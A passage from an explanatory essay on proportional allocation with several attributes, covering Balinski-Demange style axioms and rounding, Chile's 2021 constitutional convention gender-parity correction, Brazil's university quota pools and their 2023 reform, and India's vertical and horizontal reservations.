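The totals also have baselines, which can differ from one attribute to another. Cembrano, Correa and Verdugo (2022) point out in *Multidimensional political apportionment* that in elections, the seats for each district are usually set by law, often in proportion to population, while the seats for each party depend on the votes. A gender total of one half comes from neither. The fair share can combine all of these totals, but it doesn't show whether any of them is right.

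### Three axioms

The formula is one way among many to fill in a table with given totals. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Proportionality Between Matrices* (1989), Balinski and Demange asked what it should mean for such a table to be "proportional" to another one, and derived the answer for two attributes from axioms. Cembrano and colleagues' 2024 paper extends the result to any number of attributes, with three axioms:

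- **Exactness.** If multiplying the whole table by a single number meets every total, that is the answer. If the race totals had been 8 and 12, the office would have to give each combined group a fifth of its applicants.
- **Consistency.** If the office takes part of the finished table, such as the northern regions, and divides the places in it again by the same method, nothing changes. Nor can it go wrong by swapping in any other division of that part that the method allows.
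- **Homogeneity.** If two regions have the same mix of applicants and the same number of places, they get the same split.

The fair share is the only method that satisfies homogeneity, consistency and exactness. Suppose any table is placed beside a copy in which one region has twice as many applicants of every kind. The region and its copy have the same mix of applicants and the same total number of places, so by homogeneity their places are divided in the same way. By consistency, each table would give the same result on its own. Multiplying a region's applicants by a constant therefore doesn't change the allocation, and the same holds for a gender or a race. So the office can multiply every cell by its fair-share multipliers without changing the allocation. The resulting table already meets all the totals, so by exactness it is the allocation.

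This argument works only if "the same mix" means the same proportions. Cembrano and colleagues state homogeneity only for regions with identical numbers, although their proof uses the broader version, which covers regions with the same proportions. The narrower version would also allow a method that adds a term for race to a term for gender instead of multiplying them. That method would give minority women 2.8 flats instead of 2.9.

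The method therefore multiplies because of homogeneity. Homogeneity also means that, once the totals are fixed, a region can't get a different split by persuading twice as many people of every kind to apply, though it can by changing the mix of applicants.

### From fractions to whole places

Proportional shares are often fractions, such as 2.9 flats, and have to be rounded. Most countries that elect parliaments by proportional representation do this for a single attribute, party, with a divisor method. It multiplies all the votes by one number, chosen so that the rounded results add up to the number of seats. Cembrano and colleagues give the example of three parties with 129, 102 and 69 votes competing for 10 seats. Their exact shares are 4.3, 3.4 and 2.3, and rounding these to the nearest whole number fills only 9 seats. The Jefferson or D'Hondt method, which rounds down, raises the multiplier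 until the shares are 5.03, 3.98 and 2.69, which gives 5, 3 and 2 seats. The Webster or Sainte-Laguë method rounds the scaled shares to the nearest whole number and gives 4, 4 and 2.

Balinski and Demange extended this to two attributes, with one multiplier for each row and one for each column. Suppose the same votes come from two districts with 5 seats each. The parties have 84, 69 and 42 votes in the first district and 45, 33 and 27 in the second. Multiplying these votes by party multipliers of 0.07, 0.06 and 0.07 and district multipliers of 0.5 and 1 gives 2.94, 2.07 and 1.47 in the first district and 3.15, 1.98 and 1.89 in the second. These round down to 2, 2 and 1 seats in the first district and 3, 1 and 1 in the second. Each district fills its 5 seats, and the parties have 5, 3 and 2 seats in total, as before. Several Swiss cantons, including Zurich, elect their parliaments by this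 method.

If every cell contains at least one vote, such a rounding always exists for two attributes. The proof assigns a weight to each seat. Under the Jefferson method, the *t*-th seat in a cell with *V* votes has weight log(*t*/*V*), so the weight rises with each seat a cell gets and is lower in cells with more votes. A whole-number table is a proportional rounding exactly when no other table with the same totals, including tables with fractional seats, has a lower total weight. If a table with the lowest total weight contains fractions, the loop argument from the previous section removes them. Moving seats around a loop can't lower the total weight in either direction, and a rise in one direction would mean a fall in the other, so the total weight stays the same until a cell reaches a whole number.

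Mathieu and Verdugo (2021) show in *Apportionment with Parity Constraints* that, for every rounding rule, the difference between the rounded table and the fair share, summed over the cells, can be arbitrarily large in some elections. The Jefferson method can also give a party less than its exact share rounded down when there are two attributes, which never happens with one.

Rounding also matters more as the number of combinations grows. At the university with 120 combinations and 100 places, rounding down reduces many fair shares to 0. The multipliers then have to rise to fill the places, which helps the larger combinations. Rounding up would give every combination with an applicant at least one place, but there may not be enough places for that.

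### Three attributes can rule out an exact rounding

In the previous section's example, with four candidates and three attributes, no selection was valid. There can also be many valid selections, none of them proportional. In *Multidimensional Apportionment through Discrepancy Theory*, Cembrano, Correa and Verdugo construct an election with two parties, two regions and two genders. There are 10 seats, and each party, region and gender must get 5. The table shows the votes, with seats in brackets.

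| | Women, north | Women, south | Men, north | Men, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First party | 81 (2) | 40 (1) | 66 (1) | 53 (1) |
| Second party | 50 (1) | 54 (1) | 81 (1) | 48 (2) |

There are 104 ways to meet all six totals with whole seats, and the one in brackets has the lowest objective value. It still looks wrong, because the second party's southern men get 2 seats with 48 votes, while its southern women get 1 seat with 54 votes.

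No multipliers can produce it. Suppose some did, under the Jefferson method. The first party's northern women (81 votes) and the second party's southern men (48) have 2 seats each, so their scaled votes are at least 2. The scaled votes of these northern women times the square of those of these southern men must then be at least 8. The second party's southern women (54 votes), the first party's southern men (53) and the second party's northern men (81) have one seat each, so their scaled votes are at most 2 and the product of all three is at most 8. Both products contain the same multipliers, so scaling doesn't change their ratio. Before scaling, the first product is 81 × 48 × 48 and the second is 54 × 53 × 81, which is 1.24 times the first. After scaling, the second product must therefore be at least 9.9, which contradicts the limit of 8.

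The other 103 tables have higher objective values than this one, so they are not proportional roundings either. If fractional seats are allowed, the table with the lowest objective value gives one and a half seats to each of four cells. Other rules that round at a fixed fraction, such as Webster's, fail on the same election. For three or more attributes, even deciding whether a proportional rounding exists is NP-hard.

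### How far the totals can miss

One solution is to keep the proportionality and allow the totals to be slightly off. Cembrano, Correa and Verdugo prove that there is always a proportional rounding in which the total for each value of attribute *i* is off by at most α*ᵢ* places, if the sum of 1/(α*ᵢ* + 2) over all attributes is at most 1.

The one condition is that some table, possibly with fractions, meets all the totals and gives nothing to empty cells. This always holds if no cell is empty. An institution that uses many attributes will have many empty cells, so it has to check.

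For two attributes, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the totals for both can be exact, which is Balinski and Demange's result. For three attributes, 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, so each total can be kept within one place of its target, and for four, within two places. The errors can also be distributed unevenly. With three attributes, an institution can make one set of totals exact and keep the other two within 2 places, or within 1 and 4. If one attribute has only two values, as gender often does in these rules, its totals can be exact while the others miss by at most 1 and 3. If two of three attributes must be exact, no fixed limit on the error in the third can be guaranteed. Whether one can always be exact while the other two miss by at most 1 is an open question.

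The algorithm starts from the table that minimizes the objective when fractions are allowed. In every fractional cell, the scaled votes lie exactly on the rounding threshold, so rounding up or down keeps the table proportional. To decide which way to round, the algorithm adjusts the fractions while holding the group totals fixed, until some cell becomes whole, and repeats. It stops holding a group's total fixed once the group has at most α*ᵢ* + 1 fractional cells left. Rounding changes each of these cells by less than 1, so the total changes by less than α*ᵢ* + 1. Since totals are whole numbers, the change is at most α*ᵢ*.

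The condition on the sum ensures that the algorithm never gets stuck. A group that still has protection contains at least α*ᵢ* + 2 fractional cells, and each cell belongs to one group per attribute. If there are *f* fractional cells, attribute *i* therefore has at most *f*/(α*ᵢ* + 2) protected groups, which gives at most *f* equations for *f* unknowns across all attributes. Even when there are exactly *f* equations, some are redundant because every attribute's totals add up to the same number. There are therefore always fewer independent equations than unknowns, so the algorithm can keep adjusting the fractional cells.

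An error of two places matters little for a group that is due 30, but it could leave a group that is due two with none. These errors can also change the overall number of places filled. If each gender's total may be off by one, the overall total could be off by two, unless the totals for some other attribute are kept exact. *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets* (2025) improves the guarantee and also limits this overall error.

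### The parity correction in Chile

In May 2021, Chile elected a 155-member convention to draft a new constitution, under rules that combined most of these requirements. The law reserved 17 seats for indigenous peoples. The other 138 were divided among 28 districts with 3 to 8 seats each, and the winners had to reflect both party support and gender parity. Party lists had to start with a woman and alternate between women and men, according to UNDP's *Chile's Constitutional Convention* (2021), and each voter chose one candidate.

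The electoral authority worked district by district:

1. It divided the district's seats among the lists by the Jefferson method, and each list's seats among the parties on it in the same way.
2. It provisionally elected each party's candidates with the most votes.
3. If the numbers of women and men were equal, or differed by one in a district with an odd number of seats, it stopped.
4. Otherwise it took the elected candidate with the fewest votes from the over-represented gender, and replaced that person with the best-placed unelected candidate of the other gender from the same party, or from the same list if the party had none. It repeated this until the district was balanced.

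The correction reduced the number of women winning seats from 84 to 77, as The Week's *Chile* (2021) reported, although most people had expected it to help women. Guaranteeing each gender half the seats also prevents the other from winning more than half. One critic told Euronews (2021) that parity had turned out to be a way of keeping men in. The political scientist Julieta Suárez-Cao credited the rule with the women's success, because it had forced parties to look for competitive female candidates. Both may be right, since the requirement on candidates and the correction of results are separate rules, and Chile could have adopted the first without the second.

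The correction never takes a seat from a list, but it can't always achieve parity. Mathieu and Verdugo give the example of 16 seats and two parties, one with 8 female and 6 male candidates and the other with one of each. Parity requires 8 men, but there are only 7. This cannot happen if every party has enough candidates of each gender to fill half of all the seats, rounded up.

Mathieu and Verdugo also report that, in their formal model, the procedure elects the group of candidates with the most total votes that gives each party its seats and meets gender parity. The fourth step as described above does not always achieve this. Suppose a district has two seats. One party has a man with 100 votes and a woman with 10, and the other has a man with 110 and a woman with 109. Each party gets one seat, and both men are provisionally elected. The man with 100 votes has fewer votes than the other man,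 so the woman with 10 replaces him. Replacing the other man would have lowered the total by one vote instead of 90.

### National and local proportionality

Cembrano and colleagues reran the election for the 138 ordinary seats with four versions of the three-attribute method. Each treats list, district and gender as attributes of one national table of votes. The basic version takes the district totals from the law and the list totals from the national vote, and gives each gender half the seats. A second version excludes lists with less than 3% of the vote, a third guarantees a seat to the candidate with the most votes in each district, and a fourth does both.

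The errors in the table are Gallagher indices, which measure the distance between the seats and the fair share, in per cent.

| Method | Error between lists, national | Error between lists, average district | Error over all three attributes | Average votes per winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method used in 2021 | 4.6 | 14.5 | 3.9 | 14,126 |
| Three attributes | 1.8 | 18.5 | 3.6 | 14,048 |
| With 3% threshold | 3.8 | 19.0 | 3.8 | 13,848 |
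| With district winners | 1.3 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 14,406 |
| With both | 2.9 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 14,198 |

The 2021 method is more proportional within districts but less proportional nationally, because it rounds seats separately in each of the 28 districts and the rounding errors tend to go in the same direction. The largest list, an alliance of right-wing parties, had 22.8% of the votes (leaving out lists too small to win a seat under any of the methods) and got 37 seats, while the basic three-attribute method would have given it 33. The sixth-largest list, with almost 4%, got no seats in 2021 but would have had five under the basic method.

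The same thing happens with gender. The 2021 method kept the numbers of women and men within one seat of each other in every district, but the ordinary seats overall went to 70 men and 68 women, and the difference could have been as large as 14. The basic three-attribute method gives 69 seats to each. However, its average gap between women and men within a district is 1.79 seats, compared with 0.5 under the 2021 method, according to Cembrano, Correa and Verdugo.

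Nationally, the three-attribute method is clearly more proportional, but votes cast in other districts may decide which local candidates win. Guaranteeing a seat to district winners reduces this problem, and this version scores no worse than the basic one on any measure in the table. In 2021, it would have given a seat to an independent who came first in district 1 but missed out because the lists there pooled their votes. The five methods hardly differ on the combined measure, which covers all three attributes, so the choice between them depends on whether the body acts mainly for the nation or for its districts.

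The seat totals deviated from their targets by much less than the theory allows. The basic version and the one with district winners met every target exactly, and the two versions with a threshold missed gender parity by one seat. Cembrano and colleagues also simulated 1,200 elections of the same size, using four models of how votes might be distributed. Most needed no deviation from the targets. In the rest, the district totals were still exact and the gender totals were off by one seat, or very rarely by two or three. The method did slightly worse when support for lists and genders varied haphazardly between districts.

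Using national totals also makes each list's national seat count less sensitive to small changes in votes. When Cembrano and colleagues randomly changed each candidate's votes by around 5%, an average of 0.68 seats moved between lists nationally, compared with 2.37 under the 2021 method. Within districts, however, more seats moved with national totals (5.36) than under the 2021 method (3.28). All these comparisons use votes cast under the 2021 rules, and parties and voters would probably have behaved differently under other rules.

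The comparison excludes the 17 indigenous seats because Chile filled them on a separate ballot, without regard to party or district. Cembrano and colleagues suggest that ethnicity could become a fourth attribute. The general guarantee would then allow each total to miss its target by two seats. Ten peoples shared the 17 seats, so at least three of them had no more than one seat each, and falling even one seat short could leave them with none.

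## A separate quota for each combination: Brazil's universities

An institution can avoid overlapping quotas by dividing its places into pools, one for each combination of attributes, and holding a separate competition for each pool. Brazil's federal universities, which charge no tuition and have many more applicants than places, did this under a quota law that Congress passed in August 2012.

The law applies to each degree programme separately. Half of the places go to students who spent all of high school in public schools, which on average prepare students less well than private schools do. Half of those places go to students from low-income families. In both the low-income half and the other half, a share goes to students who declare themselves Black, brown or indigenous, equal to their share of the population of the university's state in the latest census. The quotas therefore depend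 on class, race and region, but not on gender. Region matters only through the census figure, and students from anywhere in the country can apply.

### Five pools

Aygün and Bó's *College Admission with Multidimensional Privileges* (2020) gives the formulas from the education ministry's 2012 guidelines. It uses "minorities" to mean Black, brown and indigenous applicants, although these groups are the majority in many states. If a programme has *q* places and minorities are a fraction *r* of the state's population, each of the two minority pools gets *qr*/4 places and each of the other two reserved pools gets *q*(1 − *r*)/4, all rounded up. The remaining places are open to competition.

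For a programme with 80 places in a state where *r* is 25%, the pools are:

| | Minority | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public school, low income | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Public school, no income claim | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Open competition | | | 40 |

The 10 minority places are only 12.5% of the 80, because the census percentage applies to the reserved half. To reach 25% of the whole programme, minority students would have to win another 10 places in open competition.

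The formula also gives minorities the same share of places in both income groups. That matches the fair share from the previous section only if race and income are unrelated among applicants. If minority applicants are poorer than the others, the fair share would give them more than 5 of the low-income places.

The income limit was originally one and a half times the minimum wage per family member. According to the Brazilian research institute Imds (2023), more than 90% of the people who registered for the national entrance exam between 2012 and 2016 qualified under it. Yet the low-income pools had no more places than the other reserved pools.

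### How an extra claim could cost someone a place

Applicants had to choose one pool when they applied. Aygün and Bó show how this could go wrong, using the example of a programme with eight places in a state where minorities make up half the population. Each reserved pool has one place, and the other four places are open. The table lists nine applicants from the highest score to the lowest.

| Applicant | School | Race | Income | Result |
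|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Private | Other | Higher | Admitted |
| 5 | Public | Minority | Low | Admitted |
| 6 | Public | Minority | Low | Rejected |
| 7 | Public | Other | Low | Admitted |
| 8 | Public | Minority | Higher | Admitted |
| 9 | Public | Other | Higher | Admitted |

Applicant 6 loses to applicant 5 in the low-income minority pool, while three people with lower scores and fewer claims get in unopposed. She would have taken applicant 7's place by hiding her race, applicant 8's by hiding her income, or applicant 9's by hiding both. Whether hiding a claim helps depends on who else enters each pool, so the system favours applicants with good information about their rivals.

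Aygün and Bó call a selection unfair if it rejects one applicant and admits another who has a lower score and only some of the first applicant's claims, or none. Separate pools are fair if cutoff scores are lower in the pools for students with more claims, as the designers seem to have assumed they would be. Otherwise, fairness can conflict with filling each pool only with people who have its exact combination of claims. In the example, filling all four reserved pools this way means rejecting applicant 6 and admitting applicant 9. The conflict doesn't arise with a single attribute, because people without the claim have no reserved pool.

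Aygün and Bó measured how common the problem was by comparing the pools' cutoffs, the lowest admitted score in each, for 3,187 programmes in the 2013 round of Sisu, the national admissions system. On average the cutoffs ran in the expected order, from 628 in the low-income minority pool to 666 in open competition. But in 1,730 programmes, or 54%, at least one pool had a higher cutoff than a pool that required fewer claims. (The paper's abstract gives 49%, which doesn't match the paper's count.) Most often, in 935 programmes, the low-income minority pool had a higher cutoff than the pool for minority students who made no income claim, by an average of 11.6 points.

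In economics at the Federal University of São Paulo, the pool for low-income students who were not minorities had 111 candidates per place and a cutoff of 732.68. Open competition had about 42 candidates per place and a cutoff of 719.26. A low-income student with 725 points would have missed a place in the first pool but could have got in through open competition.

The data don't include the scores of rejected applicants, so a reversed cutoff shows only that someone could have been rejected with a score between the two cutoffs. With an average of more than 13 candidates per place, this probably happened. In 2013 universities could phase in the law by reserving as little as an eighth of their places, and Aygün and Bó expected reversals to become rarer as the pools grew. But in the first half of 2019, universities still turned away more than 10,000 applicants who had good enough scores and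 met the quota criteria, according to the University of Macau (2024), where Bó now works.

### Opening each pool to everyone who qualifies

Aygün and Bó propose opening each pool to all applicants who have at least the claims it requires, and ranking them by score. A low-income minority student from a public school could then compete for every place in the programme. If a pool runs out of qualified applicants, its remaining places go to others, starting with those who have the most claims.

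In the example, applicants 1 to 4 still take the open places. Applicant 5 takes the low-income minority place, applicant 6 takes the low-income place, and applicant 8 takes the minority place. Applicant 7 takes the last place, which is open to anyone from a public school. The programme rejects applicant 9, who has the lowest score.

Applicants can no longer gain by hiding a claim, because an extra claim never lowers their rank for any place. A student also cannot lose to someone with a lower score and fewer claims, because she competes for whatever place that person gets.

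Under the proposed rule, some combinations lose their own guaranteed minimum. In the programme with 80 places, separate pools guarantee 15 places to low-income students who are not minorities, but the proposed rule lets low-income minority students take some of those places. If enough people of each kind apply, the programme still admits at least 5 low-income minority students, 10 minority students, 20 low-income students and 40 public-school students, with each person counting towards every group they belong to. Aygün and Bó argue that the law was meant to help disadvantaged groups and never needed an exact number of students who are poor but not minority. Anyone who thinks poor white students need their own guarantee will see its removal as a loss.

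The proposal lets policymakers choose the order in which the pools are filled, and that order can change who gets in. Suppose there is one open place and one reserved place, and the first and third of three ranked applicants qualify for the reserved one. If the programme fills the reserved place first, the first applicant takes it and the second takes the open place. If it fills the open place first, the first applicant takes the open place and the third takes the reserved one.

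### The 2023 reform

Congress revised the law in November 2023, after a debate in which congresswoman Dandara Tonantzin held up a page of Aygün and Bó's paper. Under the Presidência da República's *Lei nº 14.723, de 13 de novembro de 2023* (2023), everyone competes for the open places first, and quota applicants move on to the reserved places only if their scores are too low for an open one. This change would have helped the economics applicant with 725 points, but not applicant 6, who wasn't among the top four and lost her place because the reserved pools were separate.

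Three days later, the Ministério da Educação's *Portaria nº 2.027, de 16 de novembro de 2023* (2023) dealt with those walls. Students who miss an open place now compete for the reserved places in a fixed order, from the broadest pool to the narrowest:

1. public school, any income;
2. public school, any income, with a disability;
3. public school, any income, quilombola (from a community descended from people who resisted slavery);
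4. public school, any income, minority;
5. public school, low income, followed by the low-income pools for the same three groups in the same order.

In the example, applicant 5 now takes the general public-school place, applicant 6 the minority place and applicant 7 the low-income place. No eligible applicant is left for the low-income minority place, so it goes to applicant 8, who has priority for it as a minority student. The programme admits the same eight people as under Aygün and Bó's proposal.

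Filling the broad pools first also helps the students with the most claims, because the highest scorers among them take broad places and leave the narrow ones for others with the same claims and lower scores. *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (Aygün and Turhan, 2019) describes a similar "over-and-above" principle for India's caste reservations.

The reform lowered the income limit to one minimum wage per person, which is still the rule. In 2023, this cut the limit from R$1,980 to R$1,320, according to Rede Onda Digital's *Lula sanciona atualizações na Lei de Cotas; veja mudanças*. The reform also added quilombolas to the groups with reserved places, which had included people with disabilities since 2016. The Ministério da Educação's *Portaria nº 1.127, de 22 de novembro de 2024* (2024) then opened the half of places reserved for public-school students to students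 from rural community schools that have agreements with the state.

Brazil no longer has a pool for every combination. A Black student with a disability can compete in both the disability pools and the minority pools, but no pool is reserved for Black students with disabilities. Covering every combination of minority status, quilombola status and disability would take eight pools in each income half, instead of the current four.

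Even four can strain a small programme. Suppose the state's population is 25% minority, 0.5% quilombola and 8% disabled. The current formulas then give these pools:

| Pool | Programme with 80 places | Programme with 20 places |
|---|---|---|
| Low income: minority | 5 | 2 |
| Low income: quilombola | 1 | 1 |
| Low income: disability | 2 | 1 |
| Low income: general | 12 | 1 |
| Any income: minority | 5 | 2 |
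| Any income: quilombola | 0 | 0 |
| Any income: disability | 2 | 1 |
| Any income: general | 13 | 2 |
| Open competition | 40 | 10 |

The ministry rounds fractions up and guarantees each group at least one place if there are enough, except for quilombolas in the any-income half. In the smaller programme, low-income quilombolas are due a fortieth of a place and get a whole one. The extra places come out of the general low-income pool, which has 12 of the 20 low-income places in the large programme but only 1 of 5 in the small one.

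### Results in 2024 and 2025

In slides for the Senado Federal's *Acesso e Permanência na Educação Superior*, the ministry estimates that 9,223 students who took minority or disability places in 2023 had scores high enough for open competition. Each used up a reserved place, so the separate pools had turned an intended minimum into something close to a maximum. Under the new order, 11,806 quota applicants got in through open competition in 2024 and 26,515 in 2025.

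These numbers overstate the gain, because some of these students might previously have hidden their claims and entered open competition anyway. The new order also applied in both years, so it can't by itself explain why the number more than doubled.

Bó and Senkevics (2023), in *Proposal to change the rules for the occupation of quotas*, simulated an alternative rule on data from the first half of 2019. The rule eliminated unfair rejections without significantly changing the proportion of minority and low-income students, the average score of those admitted or the number who got their first choice. These results suggest that such a reform would mainly change which quota applicants get in, with much less effect on how many.

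The 2026 round offered 274,800 places in 7,388 programmes, the most so far, according to Jornal Panorama Minas. Applicants no longer had to guess which claims to make, but they could still list only two programmes, so they had to guess where they had a chance. Aygün and Bó's full mechanism would let students rank as many programmes as they liked, and they would gain nothing by misstating their preferences.

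### Unfilled pools

Separate pools can leave places empty while qualified applicants in other pools are rejected. Under the 2012 guidelines, a spare place in the low-income minority pool went first to other low-income students from public schools, then to minority students who had not applied as low-income, then to the remaining public-school students and finally to open competition. The 2023 law puts race and disability ahead of income, so spare places go first to minority, quilombola or disabled students, then to others from public schools, and finally to everyone else.

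According to the ministry's slides, Sisu had not been following the rule that spare places should go to other quota applicants first. When it started following the rule in 2025, 17,337 more students received offers in the main round, and the share of places filled in that round rose from 90.8% to 97.4%. Offers of low-income quota places rose by 19%, compared with 1% for other quota places. But Jornal Panorama Minas explains that universities would otherwise have filled these places from the waiting list. Much of the improvement is therefore that places were filled sooner, and some of the 17,337 students would have received a place anyway.

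### Verifying race and income

Aygün and Bó's result assumes that applicants can hide a claim they have but cannot invent one. Income is the most heavily documented claim. Under the Ministério da Educação's *Portaria Normativa nº 18, de 11 de outubro de 2012* (2012), the university adds up the gross income of everyone in the household over at least three months, takes the monthly average and divides it by the number of people. It leaves out Bolsa Família, the main cash benefit for poor families, and allowances for food and transport. It may interview applicants, visit their homes or consult the federal register of low-income households. Disability requires a medical report. A student who gives false information loses the place and may face prosecution.

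For race, the law relies on self-declaration, and Aygün and Bó set aside the possibility that white applicants might declare themselves minorities. Under the 2024 order, each university decides whether a selected student meets the conditions. Some state universities, which have their own quota systems, judge by appearance. Unesp, in São Paulo state, checks the physical features of applicants who declare themselves Black or brown, according to *Effectiveness of Quota Policies Across STEM, Biological, and Humanities Programs* (2025). At the University of São Paulo, a board examines some candidates by video, and The Brazilian Report quotes a description of this as an attempt to "simulate the eyes of society". Appearance is a sensible test if the aim is to offset discrimination based on appearance, but it has no threshold that applicants can check in advance, as income does.

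School type is easy to document, but families can change it. *Affirmative action and the choice of schools* (Mello, 2023) finds that the law increased moves from private to public schools by 31%. The students who moved came disproportionately from poorer families and weaker private schools, so most were probably not from wealthy families exploiting the quotas.

### Who got in

Otero reports in *Affirmative Action in College Education* that students at public universities resembled the applicants more closely after the law. In *Câmpus plurais*, Senkevics (2021) cites estimates that quotas account for more than half of the increased inclusion of Black public-school students in federal universities. The law's effect is hard to separate from other changes because Sisu was expanding in the same years. Congresso em Foco's *UnB foi a primeira universidade federal a adotar sistema de cotas raciais*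 summarises a study by Mello, which finds that quotas raised the enrolment of poorer students, while Sisu pushed some of them out of less competitive programmes.

*As cotas nas universidades públicas diminuem a qualidade dos ingressantes?* (2017) used national exam and university census data to simulate admissions with and without quotas. The quotas made the intake more diverse without significantly lowering entrance scores, because enough eligible students scored in the top tenth to fill the reserved places.

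In *Affirmative Action in Centralized College Admissions Systems*, Barahona, Dobbin and Otero compared applicants just above and just below the admission cutoffs. These applicants have almost the same score, so later differences between them are probably due to the offer of a place. Students who narrowly got in because of the quotas were more likely to attend university, and four years later they were enrolled in higher-quality programmes. The study found no effect on students who narrowly missed a place because of the quotas. These results cover people near the cutoffs and may not hold for a much larger quota.

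The survey *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions* (2023) finds no sign that quota students end up in programmes too demanding for them. It also finds that racial quotas raised the share of Black students at federal universities, while income quotas alone did not.

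## Reserved places that cut across each other: India

Brazil's 2012 law put each combination of school, race and income into its own pool. India also reserves places in government jobs and at publicly funded universities by several attributes at once, but it divides the attributes into two kinds. Caste, tribe and poverty split the places into separate blocks. Every block then has minimum numbers of places based on gender, disability and a few other traits, and one person can have several of these traits. The Supreme Court has written many of the working rules in a series of judgments since 1992.

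### Vertical and horizontal reservations

Indian lawyers call the blocks vertical reservations. The largest reservation, 27% of places, is for Other Backward Classes (OBC). Scheduled Castes (SC) have 15%, Economically Weaker Sections (EWS) have 10%, and Scheduled Tribes (ST) have 7.5%. The remaining 40.5% are open. The Scheduled Castes are those once treated as "untouchable", and the Other Backward Classes are a large and varied group of lower castes. According to Aygün and Turhan (2020), in *Designing Direct Matching Mechanisms for India with Comprehensive Affirmative Action*, the SC and ST percentages date from 1982, and the OBC reservation has applied to government jobs since 1993 and to universities since 2008. The EWS reservation, added in 2019, covers people outside the other three groups whose annual income is below 800,000 rupees.

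The general category is the set of people who belong to none of the four groups. Open places are those for which anyone can compete, including SC, ST, OBC and EWS applicants. Indian lawyers often use "general" and "open" interchangeably, and Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, suspects that this confusion led to a mistake that lasted 25 years.

Nobody belongs to more than one vertical group. Horizontal reservations are for groups that cut across all of them, such as women, disabled people, former soldiers and dependants of freedom fighters. Only the one for disabled people applies nationwide, but many states reserve posts for women, from 20% in Uttar Pradesh's police recruitment to 35% in Bihar. An employer with 1,000 posts, a 20% reservation for women and a 4% reservation for disabled people would have these numbers before rounding:

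| Block | Posts | Floor for women | Floor for disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 405 | 81 | 16.2 |
| SC | 150 | 30 | 6 |
| ST | 75 | 15 | 3 |
| OBC | 270 | 54 | 10.8 |
| EWS | 100 | 20 | 4 |

(With 100 posts, disabled ST applicants would be due 0.3 of a post.)

*Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* (1992), the judgment that introduced the two terms, made vertical reservations "over-and-above". As in Brazil since the 2023 reform, everyone competes for the open posts first, and an SC applicant who wins one does not use up an SC post. If 40 SC applicants are among the top 405 and take open posts, the employer still has 150 SC posts to fill, so 190 SC applicants can get jobs.

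Without horizontal reservations, the procedure has no further steps. Aygün and Turhan (2023), in *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India*, prove that it is the only procedure that meets three requirements. The highest scorers must get the open posts, a lower scorer must never get a post ahead of a higher scorer from the same group, and no reserved post may stay empty while a member of its group is without a post.

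A horizontal reservation is only a "minimum guarantee", because everyone with the trait counts towards it, however they got in. In 2007 the Supreme Court gave the example of 19 SC posts with a minimum of four women. The employer lists the 19 highest-scoring SC candidates. If at least four are women, the list stands. If only two are, the next two SC women replace the two lowest-scoring men. A vertical reservation, by contrast, adds to the places a group wins by score.

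In *Anil Kumar Gupta v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1995), the Court recommended applying horizontal reservations separately inside each block, and most institutions do. India therefore has floors for some combined groups, such as SC women and OBC women, but not for disabled women.

### A higher-scoring woman rejected

The 1995 judgment also set out how to combine the two kinds of reservation. Officials would fill the open posts by score, then the reserved posts by score, and then swap people in wherever a block did not meet a floor. But only members of the general category could be swapped into the open block.

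Sönmez and Yenmez (2019), in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?*, show the effect of this restriction in a small example with two open posts, with a minimum of one for women, and one post reserved for SC applicants. The table lists the applicants from highest score to lowest.

| Applicant | 1995 procedure | Procedure approved in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| General-category man | Open post | Open post |
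| General-category man | Rejected | Rejected |
| SC man | SC post | SC post |
| SC woman | Rejected | Open post, through the floor for women |
| General-category woman | Open post, through the floor for women | Rejected |

The SC woman loses to a general-category woman with a lower score. Economists call her complaint justified envy, because neither scores nor reservations can explain why the other woman has the post. She could have won the post by hiding her caste, but officials can often infer caste from a surname or a document. Two applicants in Maharashtra did not declare their caste, but the employer found it in the school leaving certificates it asked them for. It refused to consider them for the open posts with floors, and they sued and lost.

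A larger example from Sönmez shows who gained and lost. Women must get at least 150 of the 360 open posts and at least 18 of the 60 posts reserved for one caste. Scores in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Group | Applicants | Selected, 1995 procedure | Lowest score | Selected, 2020 procedure | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-category men | 300 | 105 | 65 | 105 | 65 |
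| Reserved-caste men | 300 | 147 | 51 | 147 | 51 |
| General-category women | 100 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Reserved-caste women | 200 | 98 | 51 | 118 | 41 |

Under the 1995 procedure, 20 posts that would otherwise go to reserved-caste women go to general-category women, while the men's results don't change. The total number of women is 168 either way, so checking that total also would not reveal the difference.

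State high courts disagreed on whether to enforce this. In a 2013 Rajasthan case, a general-category woman ranked 184th objected that OBC women had taken open posts reserved for women. Those women all ranked 125th or better, and the judges dismissed her claim. A few months earlier, the same court had ruled the other way in a case that combined 120 petitions. In 2016, a judge in Allahabad found that Uttar Pradesh had "played fraud" on constitutional principles by letting reserved-caste women take open posts reserved for women in a police recruitment drive. Sönmez and Yenmez had counted 2,067 cases on horizontal reservations in the Supreme Court and the high courts by June 2021, though not all concerned this flaw.

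The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2020). Three judges held that open posts are open to everyone, whether or not a floor applies to them. They also held that a woman from a reserved caste who gets an open post through the floor for women has won it on merit, so her caste's reserved post remains available to someone else.

The judges approved a procedure that the Gujarat High Court had laid down earlier that year and that Sönmez and Yenmez had proposed in 2019. The employer fills the open block first, considering every applicant. It takes the highest scorers with each trait until the floors are met, then fills the remaining open posts by score. It then fills each reserved block the same way, from the group's members who still have no post.

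The judgment does not require this exact procedure, but Sönmez and Yenmez prove that, if each applicant has at most one trait, it is the only one that meets four conditions: it leaves no justified envy, fills as many of the posts with floors as possible, leaves no post empty while an eligible applicant is without one, and never gives a reserved post to someone entitled to an open one. They read the Court's judgments as requiring all four.

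### Counting a disabled woman once or twice

An applicant can also have several traits. Suppose an employer must hire at least one woman and at least one disabled person, and it hires a disabled woman. Under one-to-all counting, she counts towards every floor for which she qualifies, so the employer has met both floors. Under one-to-one counting, she counts towards only one floor, and the employer must hire someone else to meet the other.

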